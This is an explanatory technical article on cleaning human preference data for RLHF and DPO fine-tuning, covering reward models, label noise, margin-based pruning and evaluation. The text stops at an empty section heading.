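# Pruning Human Preference Data with Reward Models Before Fine-Tuning

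## What are preference pairs, and how does fine-tuning use them?

Developers usually train language and image models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text or reproduce pictures from an enormous collection. It is not yet useful after this stage, because its text may ramble and its pictures may omit much of what the user requested. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples. A large share of these are comparisons, in which a person looks at two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one.

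Judging which of two answers is better is easier than writing a good one, so comparisons are relatively cheap to collect. Public collections now range from about ten thousand comparisons to almost a million, but many of the labels are wrong or arbitrary, and many comparisons are redundant. Researchers have therefore started to prune the data by scoring every comparison with a model and using only a selected part for fine-tuning. The training method itself stays the same.

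### One comparison, in numbers

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One output tells the user to blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse with cold water. The other explains why tannins cling to cotton, then recommends a dry cleaner. A labeller prefers the first. The dataset then stores a *preference pair*, which consists of the prompt, the *chosen* output and the *rejected* output. In *Clean First, Align Later*, a benchmark of methods for cleaning such data, Yeh and Li (2025) write it as a triplet $(x, y_c, y_r)$. The triplet doesn't record how sure the labeller was. Some projects collect that information and then drop it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let workers using the labelling interface of Anthropic, an AI company, say how strongly they preferred an answer.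 They then discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

To learn from such triplets, a trainer needs some link between quality and choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every output gets a number $r$, and the probability that output A beats output B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

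$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any difference into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%.

A *reward model* is a neural network that supplies these numbers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs at OpenAI from a language model that could already summarise, adding one layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimises this loss over all pairs:

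$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the *reward margin*. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the salt answer 2.0 and the dry-cleaner answer 0.8. The margin is 1.2, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. Now suppose the labeller clicked the dry-cleaner answer by mistake. With the same scores, the margin is −1.2, the probability is 0.23, and the loss is 1.46.

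The two cases also differ in how strongly they affect the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, write the slope of the loss as $\sigma(\Delta) - 1$, where $\Delta$ is the margin. The slope has size 0.23 for the correct label and 0.77 for the mistaken one, so the mistake affects the model more than three times as strongly. At a margin of −5 the size is 0.99, just under its limit of 1. The loss cannot distinguish between a mislabeled pair and a correctly labeled pair that the model has not yet learned.

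Reward model scores are only comparable between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model added 10 points to every answer about laundry, none of its predictions would change. We therefore can't conclude that the salt answer is better than a poem because it scored 2.0 and the poem scored 1.5. Margins avoid this problem because they compare two outputs for the same prompt, which is one reason pruning methods use them.

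Bai and colleagues tested whether the formula describes real choices by grouping pairs by score difference and counting how often workers had picked the higher-scored output. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the results followed the sigmoid closely. For models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, workers picked the higher-scored output slightly more often than the formula predicted. A margin of 1.2 can therefore correspond to roughly the probability the formula gives, at least on data like the training data.

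### From pairs to a fine-tuned model

The older method uses reinforcement learning. The language model writes new answers, the reward model grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-graded answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the grade that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model could drift into producing text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, where the grades are unreliable. The method works, but it requires running several large models at once and a lot of tuning.

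Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, begins with the same goal of high reward minus a penalty for drifting. Mathematicians already knew the best possible solution to that problem. It takes the starting model's probability for each output and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

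$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible output, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. So it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except probabilities from two language models, the one in training ($\pi_\theta$) and its frozen starting point:

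$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score. This log-ratio, called the *implicit reward*, measures how much more probable an output has become since training began. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a study of which pairs to select for DPO, uses it as a score without the factor $\beta$, which doesn't change the order of the pairs. Any model trained with DPO can therefore also serve as a scorer, provided someone kept a copy of the starting model.

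When training starts, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair in the dataset has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. In the wine stain example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the salt answer by 4 and lowered that of the dry-cleaner answer by 8. The margin is then 0.1 × (4 + 8) = 1.2, which gives the same 77% and the same loss of 0.26 as before. A rise of 4 makes the whole answer about 55 times as probable, or about 10% more probable per token if it has forty tokens (word pieces). DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would also be 0.26 if both answers had become less probable, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one had fallen by 12 more.

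A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and the probability of the finished picture is infeasible to compute. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao et al., 2024) explains that Diffusion-DPO makes the comparison at individual steps instead. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026) gives a version of the loss in which the trainer adds noise to both pictures in a pair. This loss falls when the model improves on its frozen copy's noise predictions more for the chosen picture than for the rejected one.

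### Who did the labelling

Work on pruning mostly reuses a few public datasets. Yeh and Li benchmark on Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, while Deng and colleagues use Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback and the TL;DR summaries. The standard image dataset is Pick-a-Pic. Papers tend to call all of this "preference data", which hides large differences in whose preferences the datasets record.

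*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected preferences through a web app where anyone could type a prompt, get two pictures, and click on the better one or declare a tie. The labellers were therefore people who wanted the pictures for themselves. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three annotators graded every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, so a user who wants pairs has to derive them from the grades. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) combined human and AI annotation and collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so one answer can be labelled more helpful and the other more harmless. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses no human labels.

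The count for the second version of Pick-a-Pic in the table comes from *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on fast image generators.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the prompts | Who labelled them | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | about 162,000 | crowdworkers, in open-ended chats | the same crowdworkers | Bai and colleagues |
| TL;DR | 64,832 | Reddit posts | hired labellers, trained by the researchers | Stiennon and colleagues |
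| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | over 95% from ShareGPT, where users post their ChatGPT conversations | about 1,000 annotators in the US, by grades | Wang, Dong and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 | more than three quarters written by language models | humans and AI jointly | Ji and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | six public datasets | **GPT-4 only** | Cui and colleagues |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,293 | users of the web app | the same users | *FestDPO* |

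Kirstain and colleagues report more than a million examples in the newer Pick-a-Pic. The count here is lower, presumably because it leaves out ties, which have no winner to train on. In the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH, workers tried to provoke the model and marked the *more harmful* answer, so the label has to be reversed before training. Bai and colleagues found that roughly twenty crowdworkers produced about 80% of their data.

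UltraFeedback is the most important dataset here because many headline results on selecting preference data depend on it. For each of 63,967 prompts, Cui and colleagues collected answers from four models chosen at random from a pool of seventeen. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, saw all four answers together and graded each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for each grade. The preference pairs are derived from these grades, so a negative margin on an UltraFeedback pair means that the scorer's ranking differs from GPT-4's, not from a person's.

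GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback reflect human preferences, but imperfectly. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets with human labels. It picked the human choice 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding human-labelled data to the training set raised the figure to 71.0%. The labels in two popular variants, Llama-UltraFeedback and Mistral-UltraFeedback, which Deng and colleagues also use, are further removed from human judgment. A model writes five new answers to each prompt, and a small reward model called PairRM scores them. The highest-scored answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scored the rejected one, so pruning these sets with a reward model means filtering the output of another reward model.

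### Measuring whether the model improved

The most common measure is the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's output to another's. It means little unless the reader knows the opponent and the judge. Rafailov and colleagues compared their models' summaries with human-written ones, using GPT-4 as the judge. DPO won about 61% of the time, and reinforcement learning won about 57% at its best. Yeh and Li instead compare a model trained on cleaned data with the same model trained on the uncleaned data. They count ties as wins, so a cleaning method with no effect could score above 50%.

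An AI judge costs almost nothing per verdict, but its verdicts depend on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare summaries from DPO with summaries from reinforcement learning. People preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked which was more concise. The first figure was lower because GPT-4 favored long, repetitive summaries, which the human raters did not. With the second prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of single verdicts, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%), so it was an adequate substitute for one more human rater.

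AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test of chat models, originally let a model raise its win rate by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the *length-controlled win rate* to correct for this. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on combining variants of DPO, describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the length difference removed. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. It also raised the score of one model trained by Deng and colleagues from 48.49% to 54.99%, presumably because the model's answers were shorter than its opponent's.

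Another measure takes fewer resources and needs no opponent. The model answers a set of test prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and the researcher reports the average. This average is independent evidence only if the reward model is a *held-out scorer*, one that was not used in selection or training. Bai and colleagues used an early form of this check. They split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then fine-tuned a language model to score well on the first reward model and tracked its scores on the second. The two sets of scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that they diverged, with the first reward model giving higher scores, which would have looked like progress without the second model for comparison.

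The remaining test is a blind human comparison, in which raters see two outputs without knowing which model made which. It is the slowest and most expensive test, but it comes closest to measuring what preference fine-tuning is meant to achieve. It still has some of the same problems as the others. Human raters favor longer outputs too. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their models over the human-written summaries dropped by about five percentage points. Raters also don't know what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues showed friends and coworkers the prompt and both pictures and had them guess which picture the original user had chosen. These raters scored 68.0%, while random guessing gets 56.8% because ties earn partial credit. PickScore, a reward model trained on the users' own clicks, scored 70.5%.

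## How much human preference data is wrong, and how does it harm a model?

Papers on preference data often give 20% to 40% as the share of wrong pairs. That range comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected published figures on how often labels differ from a trusted reference, such as an expert's choice. Such a difference isn't always a mistake, because in many pairs neither response is clearly better. Other pairs have problems that changing the label wouldn't fix.

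### What can be wrong with a pair

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had three members of their lab relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The three could choose one of the outputs or answer "both are good" or "both are bad". By majority vote, they preferred the rejected output in 25% of the pairs and called both outputs bad in another 25%, so they confirmed at most half of the original labels. With only 160 pairs, sampling error alone means the true share in which they would prefer the rejected output could be anywhere from about 18% to 32%. The relabellers agreed only moderately with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

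Yeh and colleagues derived six sources of unreliability from the relabellers' notes. One is a plain mistake, which produces a *mislabelled* pair. In their example, a user likes the board game idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The chosen output offers to invent a custom game, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. Reversing the label would fix this pair.

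Three of the sources produce *near-ties*, which have no correct label to restore. Some questions are too subjective to have a best answer. For a visitor to San Diego, one output recommends Legoland and the zoo, and the other recommends shopping and craft beer. Labellers also apply different criteria. When a user asks for a program that reads e-books aloud, one labeller may want a product name immediately, and another may prefer that the model first ask about the user's budget. Even labellers with the same criteria can disagree on how bad an answer must be to count as useless. A single labeller may feel strongly about such a pair, but many labellers would split. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) documents similar splits over length, formatting and refusals.

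The remaining sources produce pairs in which both outputs are bad. For example, a user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both outputs give practical advice. The original workers had no way to reject both. Even if they picked the less harmful answer, training on the pair teaches the model to prefer one piece of burglary advice over another.

| Source of unreliability | Kind of bad pair | Share of pairs with low agreement | Share of pairs with two bad outputs |
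|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's mistake | mislabelled | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | near-tie | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | near-tie | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | near-tie | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | two bad outputs | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | two bad outputs | 4% | 36% |

Almost all the low agreement came from differences in taste or standards. The table doesn't cover pairs where the majority preferred the rejected output, and plain mistakes are presumably more common among those.

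A *prompt nobody could answer well* can also spoil a pair. Some users greeted the model or asked it to guess their eye colour, and no answer to such prompts is much better than another. In long conversations, a bad answer from an earlier turn becomes part of the next prompt. Yeh and colleagues treat poor prompts as a cause of mistakes and subjectivity, not as a seventh source. Yeh and Li's definition of low-quality data includes bad prompts and bad outputs as well as bad labels.

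### How often labellers agree

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers behind Anthropic-HH about 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants judged pairs from the same dataset and matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Agreement has been higher elsewhere, approaching 80% among the annotators of *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators working without AI tools matched carefully verified labels 76% to 81% of the time, depending on the task type.

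None of these figures translates directly into an error rate. Suppose every pair has a correct label and two labellers each get it wrong with probability $e$, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An agreement of 63% then implies that each labeller errs about 24% of the time, not 37%, and an agreement of 80% implies about 11%. Treating every disagreement as an error in the dataset would therefore overstate the noise, unless the reference labels are almost perfect.

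Much of the disagreement is also about whether either response is better. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs, and allowed ties. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chat answers, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that ratings of preference strength, which most datasets lack, could identify many of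 the unstable labels.

Wu found that labellers may not notice when someone changes their choice. After participants had picked an answer, Wu sometimes showed them the other answer on a new page as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of 200 such swaps. Asking labellers to explain their choices is therefore a weak safeguard against errors. Missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary, since people can forget a sound judgment about an unfamiliar text.

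### What ten reward models disagreed with

Relabelling is slow, so researchers have looked for bad pairs automatically. The best-known early attempt is *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They trained ten reward models on the Anthropic-HH training set, each with the pairs in a different random order, and used all ten to score the same pairs. For every pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten reward margins.

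About 25% of the pairs had a mean margin below zero. On these pairs the models scored the rejected output higher on average, even though all ten had trained on the opposite label. Many other pairs had margins close to zero. In one, with a mean margin of 0.0027, a user wants a running routine and both outputs only ask what kind. At the high extreme, a pair with a mean margin of 9.16 has a user asking for a singer's home address. The chosen output refuses, and the rejected one supplies an address. The ten models differed most at the two ends of the ranking.

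Wang, Zheng and colleagues then compared the ranking with GPT-4's judgment on a separate validation set. GPT-4's judgment matched the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins.

The researchers divided the training set into ten equal slices by mean margin and trained a new reward model from scratch on each one. Models trained on the lowest two slices did worse than guessing on the validation set. Models trained on the next two slices, which had margins around zero, were about 50% accurate. All the higher slices produced useful models, but the top slice did not produce the best one. Its training loss quickly fell to zero, apparently because the pairs were so clear that the model could separate them by superficial patterns. The two lowest slices also became useful training data when the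 researchers reversed their labels.

In another test, they started with the lowest-margin pairs and gradually added higher-margin ones. It took a large amount of good data to overcome the harm from the bad pairs. When they instead started with the highest-margin pairs and stopped before the suspect ones, validation accuracy didn't decline during training.

These results are strong evidence that a sizeable part of Anthropic-HH contradicts the rest, but weaker evidence that this part is wrong. The ten models learned from the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and each model mostly learned the patterns that the majority of labels followed. Differences in taste could produce all three findings without any labelling mistakes. Suppose a quarter of the workers liked blunt answers and the others liked polite ones. The models would give the blunt choices negative margins.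 A model trained only on those choices would then fail on a validation set with mostly polite labels, and reversing the labels on the blunt choices would help.

The choice of test labels matters for the same reason. On the original validation set, reward models trained on the uncorrected labels scored higher than those trained on corrected or softened ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the models fitting noise, since the validation labels contain the same kinds of error. On pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled, the models trained on corrected labels were steadier and did better overall. As an outside check, GPT-4's judgments make it likely that many of the lowest-ranked labels are wrong, though GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' preferences, such as for long answers. A negative margin shows only that the reward model and the label disagree, so someone still has to determine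 which is wrong.

The estimate also depends heavily on the detection method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. It flagged 39% of Anthropic-HH, 6% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The low figure for UltraFeedback probably reflects how consistently GPT-4 applied its own standards when labeling it. It doesn't mean people would agree with 94% of the labels.

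### Clear pairs, contradictory pairs and ambiguous pairs

Developers want a better language model, so a reward model's accuracy is only an intermediate measure. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) traced how bad pairs affect the language model itself. They recorded the loss on every pair over several rounds of training and sorted the pairs into three groups. *Robust* pairs had a low loss throughout. *Non-robust* pairs had a high loss, and the model usually got them wrong. *Ambiguous* pairs had a loss that fluctuated widely, with predictions close to chance, and many of them were also hard for people to judge.

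The researchers trained reward models on half-sized subsets of each kind and on the full dataset, and used each reward model to fine-tune a language model. GPT-4 then compared the language models' answers with reference answers.

| Training data for the reward model | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Harmlessness: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust pairs | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
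| Non-robust pairs | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous pairs | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

Training on only the robust pairs beat training on the full dataset on both measures, so the harm from the other pairs outweighed the benefit of having more data. More surprisingly, the ambiguous pairs led to the worst balance of wins and losses on both measures, below even the non-robust pairs that look mislabelled. This differs from the slice experiment, where the reward model learned roughly nothing from pairs with margins near zero and the opposite of the majority view from pairs with negative margins. This may be partly because a reward model with almost random scores still changes the language model's behavior, in a direction that depends on accidental features of the data.

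A reward model that picks its own training pairs can reinforce its mistakes, because it keeps the pairs that match them. To address this, Zhang and colleagues propose *collaborative reward modelling*, which trains two reward models side by side. In every batch, each model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, by default 80% of the batch, and the other model trains on them. At the start of each round, the researchers also order the data from large margins to small ones, so that both models learn the easy pairs before they have to filter the hard ones.

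When 40% of the labels in the Anthropic-HH training data were flipped, the collaborative method reached 74.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. A single model that filtered its own batches reached 67.6%, and ordinary training without a filter reached 64.4%. Most of the gain over ordinary training therefore came from using a second model, though the two models still learn from the same noisy dataset and can share its biases.

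### Adding errors on purpose

Nobody knows the true error rate of a natural dataset, so Gao and colleagues built an artificial dataset. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model generated pairs of answers, the reward model labelled them, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels before training with DPO. Of the three methods they used to corrupt labels, one flipped them at random, and the other two made errors more likely when the two answers had close scores, which is also when people tend to make mistakes.

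The amount of corruption made a significant difference, but the kind did not. Below an error rate of 30%, ten additional percentage points of noise lowered the win rate over the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45%, but at 50% it made the model worse. Because the large reward model both determined which preferences were correct and scored the results, these figures show how DPO responds to noise under ideal measurement, not how satisfied people would be.

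Wang, Liu and colleagues, whose work on unbiased training came up earlier, instead flipped labels in existing datasets and used GPT-5 as the judge. A three-billion-parameter model trained by DPO on Anthropic-HH had a win rate over its starting point of 85.4% with the original labels, 80.4% with 20% flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. On TL;DR, the win rate fell from 72.2% to 64.6% and then to 56.1%.

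These flips were added to labels that already contained errors. If a quarter of the Anthropic-HH labels were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would raise the error rate only to 35%, because some flips would correct existing mistakes. Flipping 40% would raise it to 45%. The larger loss between 20% and 40% flipped then fits the pattern that Gao and colleagues observed. Because of the existing errors, the "0% noise" column in such experiments is not a clean baseline.

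Zhang and colleagues found that wrong labels did more harm when the original data was better. On Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, flipping 40% of the labels reduced a standard reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.9% to 60.6%. On Anthropic-HH, accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 64.4%, since it was much lower to begin with.

### Why random errors weaken learning

A short calculation explains most of this. Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer output A to output B, and let $\eta$ be the probability that an accident flips a label. The dataset then shows A winning with probability

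$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)$$

If people prefer A 90% of the time and accidents flip 20% of the labels, the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference that fits a probability is the logarithm of the odds. For the true preference this is

$$\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.2$$

and for the noisy data it is

$$\log\frac{0.74}{0.26} \approx 1.05$$

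The noise has cut the best-fitting margin by more than half, although 80% of the labels are untouched. The same happens in DPO, where the margin is implicit. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap that training should create between the two log-probabilities shrinks from about 22 to about 10.5, so the model moves less towards the preferred output.

Rearranging the formula shows what survives:

$$p_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\eta)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

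As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\eta$ is positive, so the majority preference keeps its direction but becomes harder to detect as noise increases. For close comparisons, the number of labels needed to detect it grows roughly with $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. Compared with noiseless labels, that is about 2.8 times as many at 20% noise, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. With a dataset of fixed size, moderate noise can therefore do little damage before results worsen quite suddenly, as the win rates above did.

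Wu measured the shrinkage directly by training reward models on Anthropic-HH with more and more swapped labels. The average margin halved at 16% corruption for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with two billion. The calculation predicts halving at about 19% for a 90% preference and at most 25% for weaker ones, which fits the small model fairly well and the larger one less well. Accuracy had dropped by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, because it depends on which output scores higher and not on the size of the difference, so a developer who monitors accuracy alone could easily miss the damage.

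The formula assumes that a model averages over many similar pairs. Real networks can also memorise individual labels, and the steep slope of the loss on misranked pairs makes this more likely. Noise can also lead a model to rely on shortcuts such as answer length. In Wu's experiment, scores had a correlation of 0.16 with answer length when no labels were swapped. When half were swapped, which left the labels with no information, the rank correlation was 0.39. Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers. As the number of candidates grew, the model trained on pure noise gave its picks higher and higher scores, but the model trained on unswapped labels rated them no better than random picks.

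### Errors that point in one direction

Systematic errors do not cancel out. Suppose 70% of careful readers prefer a concise answer to a padded one, but half of the labellers click on the longer answer without reading. The concise answer then wins 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the comparisons. The best-fitting score difference between the concise and padded answers falls from +0.85 to −0.62, so the model learns to score the padded answer higher. Collecting more labels in the same way would only make this wrong estimate more certain.

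Wu tested an extreme case by swapping every label among the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Gao and colleagues had found that errors on close pairs did no special harm, but their corruption never made the wrong label more likely than the right one on any pair. Wu's swaps reversed all the labels on close pairs, from which a model learns subtle differences. Wu's result is harder to reconcile with the slice experiment, in which reversing the lowest-ranked labels helped, but the two studies may have ranked the pairs differently. Sorting by the absolute size of the margin puts near-ties at the bottom, while sorting by its signed value puts suspected mistakes there.

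Real labellers make systematic errors too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people rate single prompts or answers on a scale up to 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, a gap that random lapses would not produce. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent annotators are not necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

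Software bugs can introduce the same kind of error into AI-labelled data. Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback for months until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. A reward model trained on the faulty ratings would probably have given many of those pairs positive margins, because the bug followed a rule the model could learn.

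## How does an automatic scorer rank preference pairs?

Most score-based pruning methods follow the same procedure. The researcher scores both outputs in each pair, subtracts the rejected output's score from the chosen output's score, sorts the pairs by this margin, sets a threshold, and trains on the pairs that pass. The wine stain pair, for example, has a margin of 1.2, or −1.2 if the labeller clicked the wrong answer.

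The threshold can be a fixed score or a fixed share of the data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) allows both, and gets the fixed share by cutting the ranking at a quantile. Yeh and Li removed the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs with the smallest margins and reported whichever share worked best. This slightly overstates how well the method would work on a new dataset, where the best share isn't known in advance. For *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a small model that grades other models' answers, the developers filtered four large datasets with the public reward model ArmoRM, choosing a separate threshold for each through trial training runs. These runs use up some of the computing time that a smaller dataset saves. A threshold of zero needs no trial runs, but it relies entirely on the scorer getting the sign of the margin right.

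### What the scorers cost

The first four rows of the table give Yeh and Li's upper limits for Anthropic-HH, which has about 160,000 pairs. The hours are for a machine with four H200 graphics processors. The last row describes the scorer that Deng and colleagues used.

| Scorer | Preparation | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models trained on the dataset itself | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| One public reward model | none | 1 hour |
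| Committee of six public reward models | none | 6 hours |
| Prompted language model (GPT-4o) | writing a prompt | about $350 |
| Implicit reward of a small model | DPO training on 2,000 pairs | two models read both outputs |

In the same setup, fine-tuning a language model took under three and a half hours, including an initial round on the chosen outputs alone. A committee can therefore take longer to score the data than the language model takes to train on all of it. Pruning saves computing time only if developers reuse the ranking for several training runs or train a model much larger than the scorers. They can reuse the ranking because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the scorer doesn't have to be related to the model being trained.

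### Reward models trained on the same data

A reward model trained on the dataset being cleaned learns that dataset's standards, which a model trained on other data may not reflect. However, its training data includes the labels it is supposed to check. If it has memorised a wrong label, it gives that pair a positive margin, and the mistake passes the filter.

One remedy is to train several models with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training) and average their margins. Suppose each model memorises a random third of the wrong labels, giving those pairs a margin of +1 and the other wrongly labelled pairs −2. A single model would let 33% of the mistakes through. With the average of eight models, a mistake passes only if at least six of them have memorised it, which happens about 2% of the time. The benefit is smaller in practice because some labels are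 easier to memorise, so many models will memorise the same ones.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on shuffled copies of Anthropic-HH. A quarter of the training pairs still ended up with negative mean margins, so the models had clearly not memorised everything. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen output is "That's a tough one", and the rejected output gives a paragraph of study advice. The mean margin was −5.86 with a standard deviation of only 0.75, so training had not made the models score the chosen output higher.

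Another remedy is to score each pair with models that weren't trained on it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They did this three times, which gave six models and three scores for every pair, and then ranked the pairs by average loss. For a single model, ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by margin, because the loss falls as the margin rises.

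With several reward models, ranking pairs by average margin and by average loss can give different orders. For example, a pair with margins of 3, 3 and −3 and a pair with three margins of 1 both have an average margin of 1, but their average losses are 1.05 and 0.31. Ranking by loss therefore penalises a pair heavily when even one model strongly contradicts its label.

The held-out rankings were stable. Gao, Li and colleagues also recorded the training step after which a model reliably ranked each held-out pair correctly. The rank correlation between this step and the average loss was above 0.92 for all four language models they tested. Stability doesn't show that the low-ranked pairs are labeled wrongly, and the researchers interpret them mainly as too difficult for the model. Holding data out also can't reveal a systematic error, such as a habit of clicking on the longer answer, because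 models trained on either half would learn the error, and the bad labels in the other half would look correct.

### Public reward models and committees

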